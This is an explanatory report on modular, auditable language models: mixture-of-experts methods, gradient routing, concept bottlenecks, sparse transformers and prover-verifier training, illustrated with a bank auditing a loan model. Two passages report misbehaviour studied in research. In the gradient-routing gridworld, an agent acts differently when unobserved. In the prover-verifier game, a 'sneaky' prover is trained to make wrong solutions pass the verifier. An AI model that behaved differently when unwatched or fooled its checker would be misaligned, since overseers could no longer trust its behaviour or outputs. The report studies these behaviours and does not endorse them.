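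### Replacing one skill at a time

Freezing the shared layers works while a model is mainly learning from large amounts of text, but it fails in post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions, use tools or reason through problems. In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026), a tool-use expert trained with the shared layers frozen scored 20.3 on a test of calling outside functions, barely above the 19.6 of a model without that training, because it couldn't learn the special tokens that function calls require. The expert scored 46.4 when the layers that read and produce tokens were unfrozen.

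Their method, called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), therefore unfreezes the shared layers in stages:

- While an expert trains on a large body of text about its subject, all the shared layers stay frozen.
- While it trains on example answers, the layers that read and produce tokens can change.
- During reinforcement learning, everything except the original model's own feed-forward networks can change.

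Experts don't need all three stages, and the tool-use and safety experts went through only the second. Afterwards, the developers averaged the shared layers from the separate runs and trained a new router on 5% of the example answers.

Morrison and colleagues added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a model with 7 billion parameters. The merged model scored 49.1 overall. An ordinary model retrained on all the example answers and reinforcement learning tasks scored 47.8, and one whose retraining also included the large bodies of text scored 50.5. A model made by averaging four separately trained specialists, without a router, scored only 6.5.

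BAR's main advantage is easier maintenance. Replacing the code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed no other category's score by more than two. A developer who adds subjects one by one and retrains on everything each time has to process 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 subjects' worth of data. For five subjects, that is 15 subjects' worth, compared with five for BAR. A bank that had validated such a system would still have to recheck it after an upgrade, but could reasonably expect most of the old results to hold.

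BAR's parts are less independent than FlexOlmo's. Adding new skills weakened an old one, as the merged model scored 38.7 on chat, compared with 48.9 for the original. Retraining also lowered the chat score, to about 43. Each expert contains more than its own subject because it also trained on general examples, without which experts lost much of their general ability. The mathematics expert also can't be used in isolation. When the model ran only one expert per token, its mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 12.2, below the original model's 23.6.

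Deleting the code expert would also leave some of the code training behind, because the averaged layers contain part of what each run learned. To remove all of it, the developer would have to average the layers again without the code run and retrain the router.

### Letting groups of experts form during training

All these methods require someone to choose the subjects in advance. Ai2 objects that labelling an entire training corpus is expensive and often ambiguous, and that fixed subjects leave it unclear which experts should handle a new subject. EMO, which Ai2 released in May 2026, uses document boundaries instead, on the assumption that the tokens in a document usually concern the same subject.

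For each document of T tokens, the training program averages the router's weights over all the tokens and selects a pool of d experts:

D = the d experts with the largest values in (1/T) Σ p_t

The model sets the weights of every expert outside the pool to zero, rescales the rest to add up to one, and routes each token to k experts from the pool. With ten experts, a pool of four and two experts per token, the model might use only experts 2, 3, 7 and 9 for a clinical note, with two of them processing each token. It could use a different four for a film review, even though neither text is labelled by subject.

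The pool size varies randomly from document to document because, in earlier trials with a fixed pool of 32, the model worked best with about 32 experts and less well with other numbers. Load balancing has to cover many documents because, within a micro-batch, it would push a document's tokens towards different experts while the pool limited them to a shared set. Ai2 found that this conflict made training unstable.

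EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for each token. It has 128 experts, including one shared expert that is always on, and uses eight per token. Ai2 trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a final phase. It then tested each model with all its experts and with only those most relevant to each subject. GSM8K in the table is a set of grade-school math problems.

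| Experts kept | MMLU, standard model | MMLU, EMO | GSM8K, standard model | GSM8K, EMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.4 | 42.8 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 39.4 | 42.5 | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 30.8 | 41.4 | 2.4 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 36.1 | 2.9 | 6.9 |

According to Ai2's summary, EMO loses about 1 percentage point when it keeps 25% of its experts and about 3 points when it keeps 12.5%, while the standard model loses about 10 and 15 points at those same levels. Choosing which experts to keep takes little data. Ai2 ranked them by the average weight the router gave them on sample questions, and a single sample that included worked examples was enough.

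Ai2 also says that the full EMO matches the standard model, which is slightly generous. EMO is 0.4 points ahead on MMLU but behind on the other four measures. It scores 63.1 against 63.9 on a group of nine multiple-choice tests, 57.9 against 59.7 on five tests that require written answers, 18.5 against 19.3 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 12.0 against 13.9 on GSM8K. These gaps are small, but the experiments used small models and don't establish whether the gaps would grow or shrink in a much larger one.

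Small groups of experts also do badly on mixed material. MMLU has a category called "other" for questions that fit no main subject. In a shorter training run, EMO's groups of 32 and 8 experts did worse on it than models of the same size trained from scratch. Ai2 left this category out of its averages because it doesn't represent a specific subject, and takes the weak result as evidence that abilities are concentrated in particular groups. That interpretation seems fair, but someone who deploys a small group still has to know in advance what users will ask.

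Developers can partly add this structure late in training. Ai2 trained the standard model on a trillion tokens, then applied the document rule only during the final phase. With 32 experts, the resulting model scored 38.8 on MMLU, between the standard model's 30.8 and EMO's 41.4. Ai2 also trained a group of 32 experts separately and put it back into the full EMO. The full model improved, but not to the level of the separate group.

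To see what the groups specialise in, Ai2 took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters according to which experts the router favoured. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, then wrote a short description of each cluster. The descriptions for EMO included health and wellness, news reporting, US politics and elections, and film and music reviews. Those for the standard model included prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In EMO, nearly all the tokens of a health article fell into the health cluster. In the standard model, they were spread across many clusters, with the largest share in one for possessives and definite articles.

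The training rule partly explains this, since it makes the tokens of a document share experts, but it does not require two health articles by different writers to use the same ones. Ai2 checked this with 20 million documents already labeled with 24 subjects. In the standard model, the mixes of experts used for most pairs of subjects had a similarity above 0.6, where 1 means identical. In EMO, most pairs were below 0.4, and related subjects were more similar than unrelated ones. The pattern was strongest in the later layers and weak in the early ones.

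### What an auditor can do with separable parts

An auditor can disable neurons in a monolithic model and see what changes, but usually can't tell which training data gave those neurons their function. Each FlexOlmo expert is trained on a known dataset, and the model still works when that expert is removed. Suppose a bank uses such a model to assess loan applications, and a credit bureau trained one of the experts on the bureau's files. If the auditor removes that expert and the model approves an application it had refused, the bureau's data affected the decision. If the bureau later finds errors in its files, the bank also knows which expert to retrain.

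If the refusal persists after an expert is removed, the result is harder to interpret. The router now sends the same tokens to other experts, which may have learned the same pattern from other data. Much of the computation also happens outside the removable experts, because all tokens pass through the attention layers and the FlexOlmo router often selects the public expert too. Removing private experts one at a time can't identify a fault in these shared parts.

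The router's choices may be useful evidence even if the auditor removes nothing. Ai2 suggests that it may deserve a closer look when a model answers a mathematics question using experts associated with creative writing or low-quality web pages. Ai2 lists this as a future direction and reports no test of it. Such a signal could raise false alarms. The merged Llama model, for example, sent simple arithmetic to its code expert.

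An auditor can know where an expert's training data came from without knowing what the expert computes. The credit bureau's expert is a set of feed-forward networks with billions of parameters, as hard to interpret as any others in the model. It may have raised the applicant's estimated risk because of a missed payment, or because of a postcode that serves as a proxy for ethnicity. The auditor would see the same change from refusal to approval in both cases. The same limit applies to gradient routing, a training method that confines what a network learns from chosen data to chosen parameters.

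## Do the parts of a modular network have functions a person can name?

A mixture of experts is structurally modular because its developers built it from separate parts. It is functionally modular only if each part also does one job that a person can describe. Ruder and colleagues define a modular system as one in which structure and function match, so that each module has a unique purpose and the system reuses it consistently for that purpose.

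### Measuring structure and function

In a network without built-in experts, researchers look for structure by grouping neurons that are strongly connected to each other or respond together. The groups they find depend on the method. Ruder and colleagues cite work in which grouping neurons by their relation to the input gave different groups from grouping them by their relation to the output.

To establish a function, researchers can check which inputs activate a part, what the part adds to the output, and what the model can no longer do without it. In a mixture of experts, the easiest of these to measure is how often the router selects expert E for tokens from subject D:

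specialisation(E, D) = N(E, D) / N(D)

Here N(D) is the number of tokens from the subject and N(E, D) is the number of those tokens that go to the expert. If a router selects 6 of 64 experts per token, each expert would process 6/64, or about 9.4%, of tokens if all were used equally. An expert that processes 30% of French tokens is therefore selective for French. It might handle French grammar, accented letters or something else common in French text, but we can't tell which from the share alone.

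### What the router responds to

*MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to DeepSeekMoE, which has 64 routed experts and selects six per token. Only a few experts strongly favoured English books, French questions or grade-school mathematics, and most showed little preference. Using only the top expert for each token raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by just 5%. A layer's output was also very similar with one expert and with six, partly because both versions include the same representation carried over from earlier in the model.

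Other models depend more on the rest of their experts, as the merged BAR model did in mathematics. Even if each token needs only one expert, a whole subject may need most of them, because different tokens use different experts. That would fit Ai2's finding that its standard model lost much of its accuracy when it kept only the 32 experts used most for a subject.

*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) reports surface-level grouping like that in Ai2's standard model in models that process both text and images. The models' internal representations of words grouped better by part of speech than by subject. Their representations of images grouped clearly by subject, with medical images from different datasets close together.

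Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain such patterns by the router's arithmetic. The router multiplies a token's representation h by a matrix P, so for two tokens i and j the difference in scores is

g_i − g_j = P(h_i − h_j)

Tokens with nearly the same representation get nearly the same scores and go to similar experts. Tokens with very different representations can also go to similar experts, because P can give them similar scores. Wang and colleagues confirmed both points in five models. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the word "apple" went to mostly the same experts in the first layer whether the text was about everyday life or programming. The overlap shrank in later layers, where the representation contains more of the context.

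On this account, an expert's specialty is whatever its tokens' representations have in common, which may not correspond to any human category. Wang and colleagues found that when different models answered the same mathematics question, their expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. In some deep layers, unrelated prompts activated almost identical experts, but their answers activated different ones. An auditor who records routing only for the prompt could therefore miss the experts that matter for the answer.

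Wang and colleagues conclude that understanding specialisation is at least as hard as understanding the representations themselves. Their account gives good reason not to infer an expert's function from the share of tokens it receives. But the account explains only how a token reaches an expert, not what the expert does with it, so an expert could still have a function that a person can name.

### Labelling experts by what they add

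Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, measured an expert's contribution at each token as the size of its output multiplied by its routing weight. They collected the 20 passages in which this contribution peaked highest, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model, then described the expert's function in one sentence. In a separate test, the same model used the description to distinguish ten passages that activated the expert from ten that activated other experts.

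The descriptions were often narrow. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, another completed the endings of chemical names, and a third responded to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in small tasks rather than in whole subjects or types of token. This would explain why a subject such as biology needs so many experts.

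Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed passages and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. That is good, but accepting all 20 passages would already score 0.67. The descriptions were also based on the passages in which each expert contributed most, and an expert may do something quite different on the many tokens where it contributes less.

To test whether the descriptions predict an expert's effect, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences for 30 experts in OLMoE, an open model from Ai2. For example, in "the elephant in the room", the expert should activate at "the" and make "room" more likely. The expert usually ranked first or among the top eight contributors to the expected word in its layer. Ranking first is better evidence, because OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router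 selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, but it would leave out a randomly chosen expert 87.5% of the time.

The test estimates each expert's direct contribution without removing the expert, so it can't show whether the model would have produced the same word without that expert. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating the labels as tentative and checking them by removing experts. A label such as "closes LaTeX brackets" gives an auditor a useful hypothesis about where to look, but it is not yet an explanation of an output.

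They also found that, across 12 models and 58 concepts, a single neuron in an expert usually detected a concept better than a single neuron in an ordinary feed-forward network. The advantage was larger in models that ran a smaller fraction of their experts per token. But the researchers tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, then used the best expert in the model. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the router's sorting, or from having more candidates to choose from.

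### Specialisation within and across experts

Neurons may also be a better unit than experts for finding subjects. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored each neuron by its contribution to a layer's output:

I = √(Σ (p·a)²) × ‖w‖

Here p is the routing weight of the neuron's expert, a is the neuron's activation, and w is the set of weights that carries the activation to the output. The sum runs over all tokens in a sample of text. Zhou and colleagues compared the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer of six models across samples of chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% expected by chance.

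These neurons were spread unevenly over mixed experts. For a typical subject, 13% to 23% of experts each held an unusually large share of the neurons important only for that subject, and together they held 66% to 83% of those neurons. The router also tended to select these experts more often for that subject. An expert can therefore specialise partly in medicine while also doing much other work, which explains why some studies find experts for particular subjects and others do not.

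The top neurons also depended on the format of the text. Multiple-choice questions and free text in the same category shared only about 35% of their top neurons, while two samples in the same format shared more than 60%. An auditor who used multiple-choice exam questions to find a model's "medical neurons" could miss many of those it uses to write advice to a patient.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the ranking of neurons kept changing during pretraining, even when the ranking of experts looked stable, but barely changed during post-training. A map of neurons made after pretraining may therefore stay useful through post-training, though a neuron can keep its rank and still change what it computes. The map also shows only which neurons matter for medicine, not whether a given neuron recognises drug names, recalls side effects or contributes to a diagnosis.

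### Whether training finds the right division of labour

Nobody knows the correct division of labour for a language model, so these studies have no answer key. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, made one by generating data from known rules. In the simplest version, each example contains two numbers and a label c that says which rule applies:

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

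One rule might be 2x₁ + x₂ and another x₁ − 3x₂. For the inputs 4 and 1, the answer is 9 under one rule and 1 under the other. A network with one module per rule could divide the work perfectly by using a different module for each. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs:

- a monolithic network with no modules;
- a modular network that learns from the numbers and the label which modules to use;
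- a modular network that chooses modules from the label alone;
- a modular network with the correct module for each rule fixed in advance.

They trained about 20,000 networks of several types, with between 2 and 32 rules, and measured collapse and specialisation. One measure of collapse is

C = 1 − R × min p(m)

where R is the number of rules and p(m) is how much the network uses module m. With four rules and perfectly even use, the least-used module has a share of 0.25 and C is 0. If the network never uses one of the modules, C is 1. Even use does not guarantee specialisation, because every module might contribute equally to every rule. Mittal and colleagues therefore also measured how far the network was from having one module for each rule.

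The network with the correct modules fixed in advance usually performed best, especially when there were many rules. The ordinary modular network beat the monolithic one, but often by only a small margin. The ordinary modular network left some modules underused and gave others several rules, and both problems grew with the number of rules. Choosing modules from the label alone helped a little, but training still did not find the perfect division, though the network could represent it.

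The networks were small, with generic settings and no load-balancing penalty, which Mittal and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy. The result shows that building modules into a network and training it end to end is not enough to make the modules divide the work well, even when a clean division exists and would improve performance. It doesn't show that large models can't divide their work well.

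### Why data alone can't identify the factors

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) also describes a mathematical obstacle for networks that try to recover the separate factors behind unlabelled data, such as the size and brightness of an object in a picture. A network would be easy to read if each of its internal numbers matched one factor, but a network whose numbers mix the factors can fit the data equally well.

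Suppose that two factors, z₁ and z₂, are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2
u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new numbers are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. If one network turns z₁ and z₂ into pictures, a second can convert u₁ and u₂ back into z₁ and z₂ and then make pictures in the same way. Both networks produce the same pictures with the same probabilities, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them, even though u₁ and u₂ each mix size with brightness.

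Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of two or more independent factors, whether or not they follow bell curves. In the more than 12,000 models they trained, random starting values and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Without labels, nobody could reliably identify the models that had separated the factors well.

Separation is still possible under the proof, but only if something besides the unlabelled data favours one set of factors. Labels, restrictions on the network or assumptions about how factors change can do this. EMO's assumption that a document usually has one subject plays a similar role.

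### Gradient routing

Gradient routing uses labels to decide where in a network learning takes place. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, start by choosing some data and a region of the network to learn from it. The model processes all the data in the usual way, with every part active. For the chosen data, however, the training program blocks the learning signal outside the region. In simplified form, the update for parameter j on data point z is

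θ_j ← θ_j − η m_j(z) ∂L(z)/∂θ_j

The mask m_j(z) is 1 if data z may change parameter j and 0 if it may not. A mask of 1 everywhere gives ordinary training. Developers can later delete the region and briefly train the remaining network on other data to repair the damage.

In a small test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, with a penalty that discouraged unnecessary activity. A new decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. Separating the data would not have been enough, because networks trained on only one set of digits learned codes that also worked well for the other set. A part's abilities can therefore extend beyond the data it was trained on.

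Cloud and colleagues also trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the learning signal for the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal representation. Related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same number, although the researchers had not routed them. Increasing that number made the model write about California.

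The researchers call this absorption. Once a region has learned a useful feature from labelled data, it also helps with related unlabelled data. This reduces the remaining error, so training pushes other parts of the network less strongly to learn the same feature. Absorption depends on the region being active for unlabelled data during training. In a comparison method that gave labelled and unlabelled stories to separate experts, the general expert learned the unwanted subject from the unlabelled stories, so deleting the other expert did not remove that knowledge.

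In that comparison, the researchers tried to remove a 28-million-parameter model's ability to predict children's stories that mentioned forests or trees, which made up 20% of the stories. When only some of the forest and tree stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of the ability than discarding the labelled stories and training again. When all of them were labelled, discarding them made the ability hardest to restore by retraining. Routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers routed.

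In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.687 on virology text and by 1.939 on ordinary web text, so the deletion initially damaged the whole model. The researchers repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text, then tried to restore the lost knowledge with two virology documents. After this, the loss on virology text was still 0.182 higher than at the start, and the loss on web text was 0.032 higher.

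A rise of 0.182 means the model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on average, compared with about 3% less for web text. The difference was almost as large when the researchers excluded the 20 routed tokens, so the method affected more than those tokens. But the model was only somewhat worse at virology, which falls well short of removing a dangerous capability.

Cloud and colleagues also trained an agent to move around a small grid, reach diamonds and avoid ghosts. They could check which it had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell when they would be able to check. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid ghosts when observed and seek nearby ones when unobserved. With gradient routing, they used the checked episodes to train separate diamond and ghost experts, then ran only the diamond expert. This did about as well with checks on 5% of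 squares as other methods did with six times as many checks. The grid is a very simple setting. The method also needs the remaining expert to behave sensibly by itself, and Cloud and colleagues say that this is not true of experts in general.

### Later work on localising knowledge

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) applies the mask directly to parameter updates rather than to signals passing between layers. This version, called selective gradient masking, interferes less with what the model should keep. The researchers trained a model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. For a given loss of performance elsewhere, selective gradient masking removed more of this knowledge than leaving biology articles out of the training data, even when articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment were left out too.

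The method also tolerated errors in the labels. In a separate test on English and Spanish text, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove, unlabelled Spanish examples still changed mainly the parameters reserved for Spanish, which supports the idea of absorption. The trade-off remains, however, because biology overlaps with medicine and chemistry, and the more knowledge subjects share, the more a developer has to give up to remove one of them.

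*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers added two small sets of parameters, one to keep and one to discard. When they detected an unintended behaviour in training, they blocked the update to the first set and doubled the update to the second. Doubling keeps the total pressure to learn about the same as in ordinary training.

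A bank could in principle use gradient routing to confine what its loan model learns from postcodes to one part of the network, then delete that part. That part might also absorb related information, such as street names, but it might not absorb every proxy for ethnicity, so the bank would still have to test the finished model's decisions.

### Recovering the parts afterwards

Gradient routing requires developers to decide what to separate before training. Parameter decomposition starts with a finished, ordinary model and tries to divide its weights into components with distinct jobs. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed one version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. It writes the trained weights as a sum:

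W = W₁ + W₂ + … + W_n

The components of a decomposition must sum to the network's original weights, and each should be as simple as possible. The network should also need only a few of them for any one input. Suppose a small network has learned both to add numbers and to sort words. A good decomposition would put the weights for adding in one component and those for sorting in another, even if both tasks use the same neurons.

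There are infinitely many ways to write a set of weights as a sum, so the same problem arises as with unlabelled data. The method selects one by preferring simple components, few of them active at once. This preference is an extra assumption, so if a model's real mechanisms are complicated or work mostly in large groups, the method could produce a neat division that misrepresents them.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey test the components more directly. They train a predictor of how important each component is for a given input, then randomly weaken the components it rates as unimportant. The output should stay nearly the same. This gives stronger evidence of what caused an output than describing an expert from the passages that activate it most, because the researchers change the computation and observe the result. But both papers tested their methods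 on small networks whose mechanisms were largely known, so their success does not show that the methods work on large language models. Someone also has to work out what each component does before naming it.

If decomposition works on large models, designing them with separate parts will matter less for inspection. An auditor could decompose whichever model performs best without asking its developer to train it differently. Developers could still make decomposition easier by training models with few connections, as in weight-sparse transformers.

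Removing a capability is harder after training. Cloud and colleagues cite work in which models quickly relearned a concept after researchers had pruned the neurons associated with it, perhaps because it is difficult to locate all the relevant parts of a finished network. Developers who know they may want to remove knowledge of virology therefore have a reason to confine it to one part of the network during training. But they can't do this for a fault nobody anticipated, such as a loan model's preference for formal writing. To find the cause of such a fault, an auditor has to work with whatever parts the finished model has.

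## Can models be chosen or trained for being auditable?

A model's developer can influence how readable it is, but an auditor who receives the finished model cannot. Gradient routing lets a developer choose which part of a network learns something. A developer can also compare several models that perform about equally well and keep one that people can check, if there is one.

### Many models that are almost equally good

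In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well while relying on different variables. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the corresponding set of models for a class F, a loss L, a best model f* and a margin ε:

R = {f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

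If a bank's best credit model has a loss of 0.500 and the bank accepts a margin of 0.010, the Rashomon set contains every model with a loss of at most 0.510. The bank could then pick the model in that set that its auditors find easiest to check.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a large Rashomon set often contains an interpretable model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains this geometrically. It treats each model as a point, with similar models close together, and assumes that every complex model has a simpler one within a distance δ. If four balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, each contains a different simpler model, so the set has at least four. A larger set has room for more balls.

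*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes large Rashomon sets to noise. For example, whether someone repays a loan depends partly on illness, divorce and other events that no application form records, so a complicated model has little real advantage over a simple one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the Rashomon set is probably large if very different methods, such as decision trees and neural networks, perform about equally well on a dataset.

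Results on tabular data fit the argument. Chen and colleagues' readable credit model slightly outperformed the best neural network they tested, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* describes a competition dataset for which accurate interpretable models existed, although the organisers had thought there were none. Rudin is cautious, however, writing that such models "often" exist and may be hard to find.

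Choosing the readable member can also change who gets a loan. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term predictive multiplicity for disagreement between equally good models about individual cases. If two models each decide 900 of 1,000 applications correctly, they can disagree on as many as 200. Models with similar accuracy can also give very different explanations for the same predictions, as in work on self-driving cars cited in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025). Reading one model therefore shows how that model decides, but not necessarily how another equally accurate model decides or why borrowers default.

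### Does the argument reach language models?

Part of the geometric argument applies to language models. Very different settings of a language model's weights can give nearly the same loss, so the Rashomon set is probably large. But the argument also requires a simpler model close to every complex one, and nobody has found a points table or a short list of rules that predicts text nearly as well as a transformer. *Interpretable Machine Learning* extends the argument to image recognition, where some networks built to compare a picture with stored cases were as accurate as unrestricted ones. Those are still neural networks with only some readable parts, and the argument probably doesn't justify expecting more than that for language.

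The margin is also harder to set. A language model's loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model within a small margin of the best could still be much worse at a rare skill, such as reading contracts. Training a large model is too expensive for a developer to make thousands and keep the clearest, so developers who want an auditable language model have to build that requirement into training.

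### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts first and calculates its answer from them. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes this as two functions:

ĉ = g(x)
ŷ = f(ĉ)

For a loan file x, the concepts ĉ might be "stable income", "high debt" and "recent missed payment", each with a value between 0 and 1. An inspector who disagrees with a value can correct it and run f again.

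Training requires examples that people or another model have labelled with the concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the concept predictor g and the answer predictor f. Developers can train them separately, with f learning from the true concept labels, or train g first and then train f on g's predictions. They can also train both at once on a weighted sum of the concept error and the answer error, in which case the answer error also changes the concepts g learns.

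The usual measure of success is how accurately the model predicts the concepts, but accurate concept predictions can carry extra information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* discusses a model that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, such as "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". When the digit is neither, the model's accuracy should be no better than chance, but it is much higher. The concept values are probabilities, and the difference between 0.02 and 0.001 can reveal something about the shape of a 7. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps predict "male".

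Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as the information that the predicted values ĉ give about the answer y beyond what the yes-or-no concepts c already give:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose that half of the applicants with a certain set of concepts default, so the uncertainty is one bit. If the exact concept values let the model predict each outcome with 90% confidence, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits and the leakage is 0.53 bits. An inspector would see "stable income: 0.91" and not know that the second decimal place affected the prediction.

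Rounding the concepts to yes or no reduces leakage, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that some remains. Separate training also helps. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), an existing model writes descriptions of pictures, and a classifier learns from the descriptions without seeing the pictures. The classifier's errors can't change how the first model writes, but habits of wording could still leak information, as with the loan reader that might describe an informal applicant's income as "uncertain".

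A strict bottleneck reduces accuracy because, as *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, it may discard useful information that no concept covers. The problem is worse for language, where no short list of concepts covers everything a text might be about. Early bottleneck models for text mostly did classification. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes several, including some in which a language model proposes the concepts.

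The company Guide Labs has since built a general language model this way. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. They then placed a concept module just before the layer that produces the output. The module splits the model's internal representation into three parts, so the score of a possible next token y is

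score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + e·W_y

Here k comes from the labelled concepts, u comes from about three times as many unlabelled concepts that the model learns on its own, and e is the remainder. W_y is the set of output weights for the token. Because the parts are added together, an inspector can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a token.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, the concept module worsened results, but the loss did not seem to grow with scale. Those experiments are hard to interpret because the concept library made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% at full size. Still, Steerling-8B performs much better than one would expect if readable concepts were incompatible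 with a capable language model.

The auditability results are less clear. The concept module accounts for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to the output, but this figure includes unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction an inspector can put into words. A language model compared each labelled concept's name with the words the concept promotes and gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept called "sports" could also contain information about gender. An inspector could then know exactly how much the concept contributed without knowing everything it represents.

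### Weight-sparse transformers

Concept bottlenecks make one layer readable but leave the earlier layers unchanged. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to simplify the whole network. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense networks and gradually raised the number of zeros until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

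To measure auditability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without raising the error above a fixed level. They held each removed part at its average activity so it could no longer respond to the input. The remaining connections formed the circuit for that task, and fewer connections meant an easier audit.

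The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. The one for quotation marks had nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies the second neuron's value to the point where the quotation has to close. Removing only this circuit badly damaged performance, so the model did depend on it.

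Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. Their model determined whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. They therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability.

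Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same capability, and Gao and colleagues think these models will probably never reach the frontier. The team had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Even at this size, a researcher needed about a day to understand one circuit, and the three circuits the team studied closely were among the simplest.

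Another use of sparse models, which may take less compute, is to study an ordinary, dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activity of each into that of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A second test had a weaker effect, so the method is promising but not yet a way to audit dense models.

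### Prover-verifier games

A developer can also keep the network's design and train it to write answers that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems, as ordinary training does. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

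The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

- The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those that provers wrote in earlier rounds.
- The prover receives a role for each problem. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

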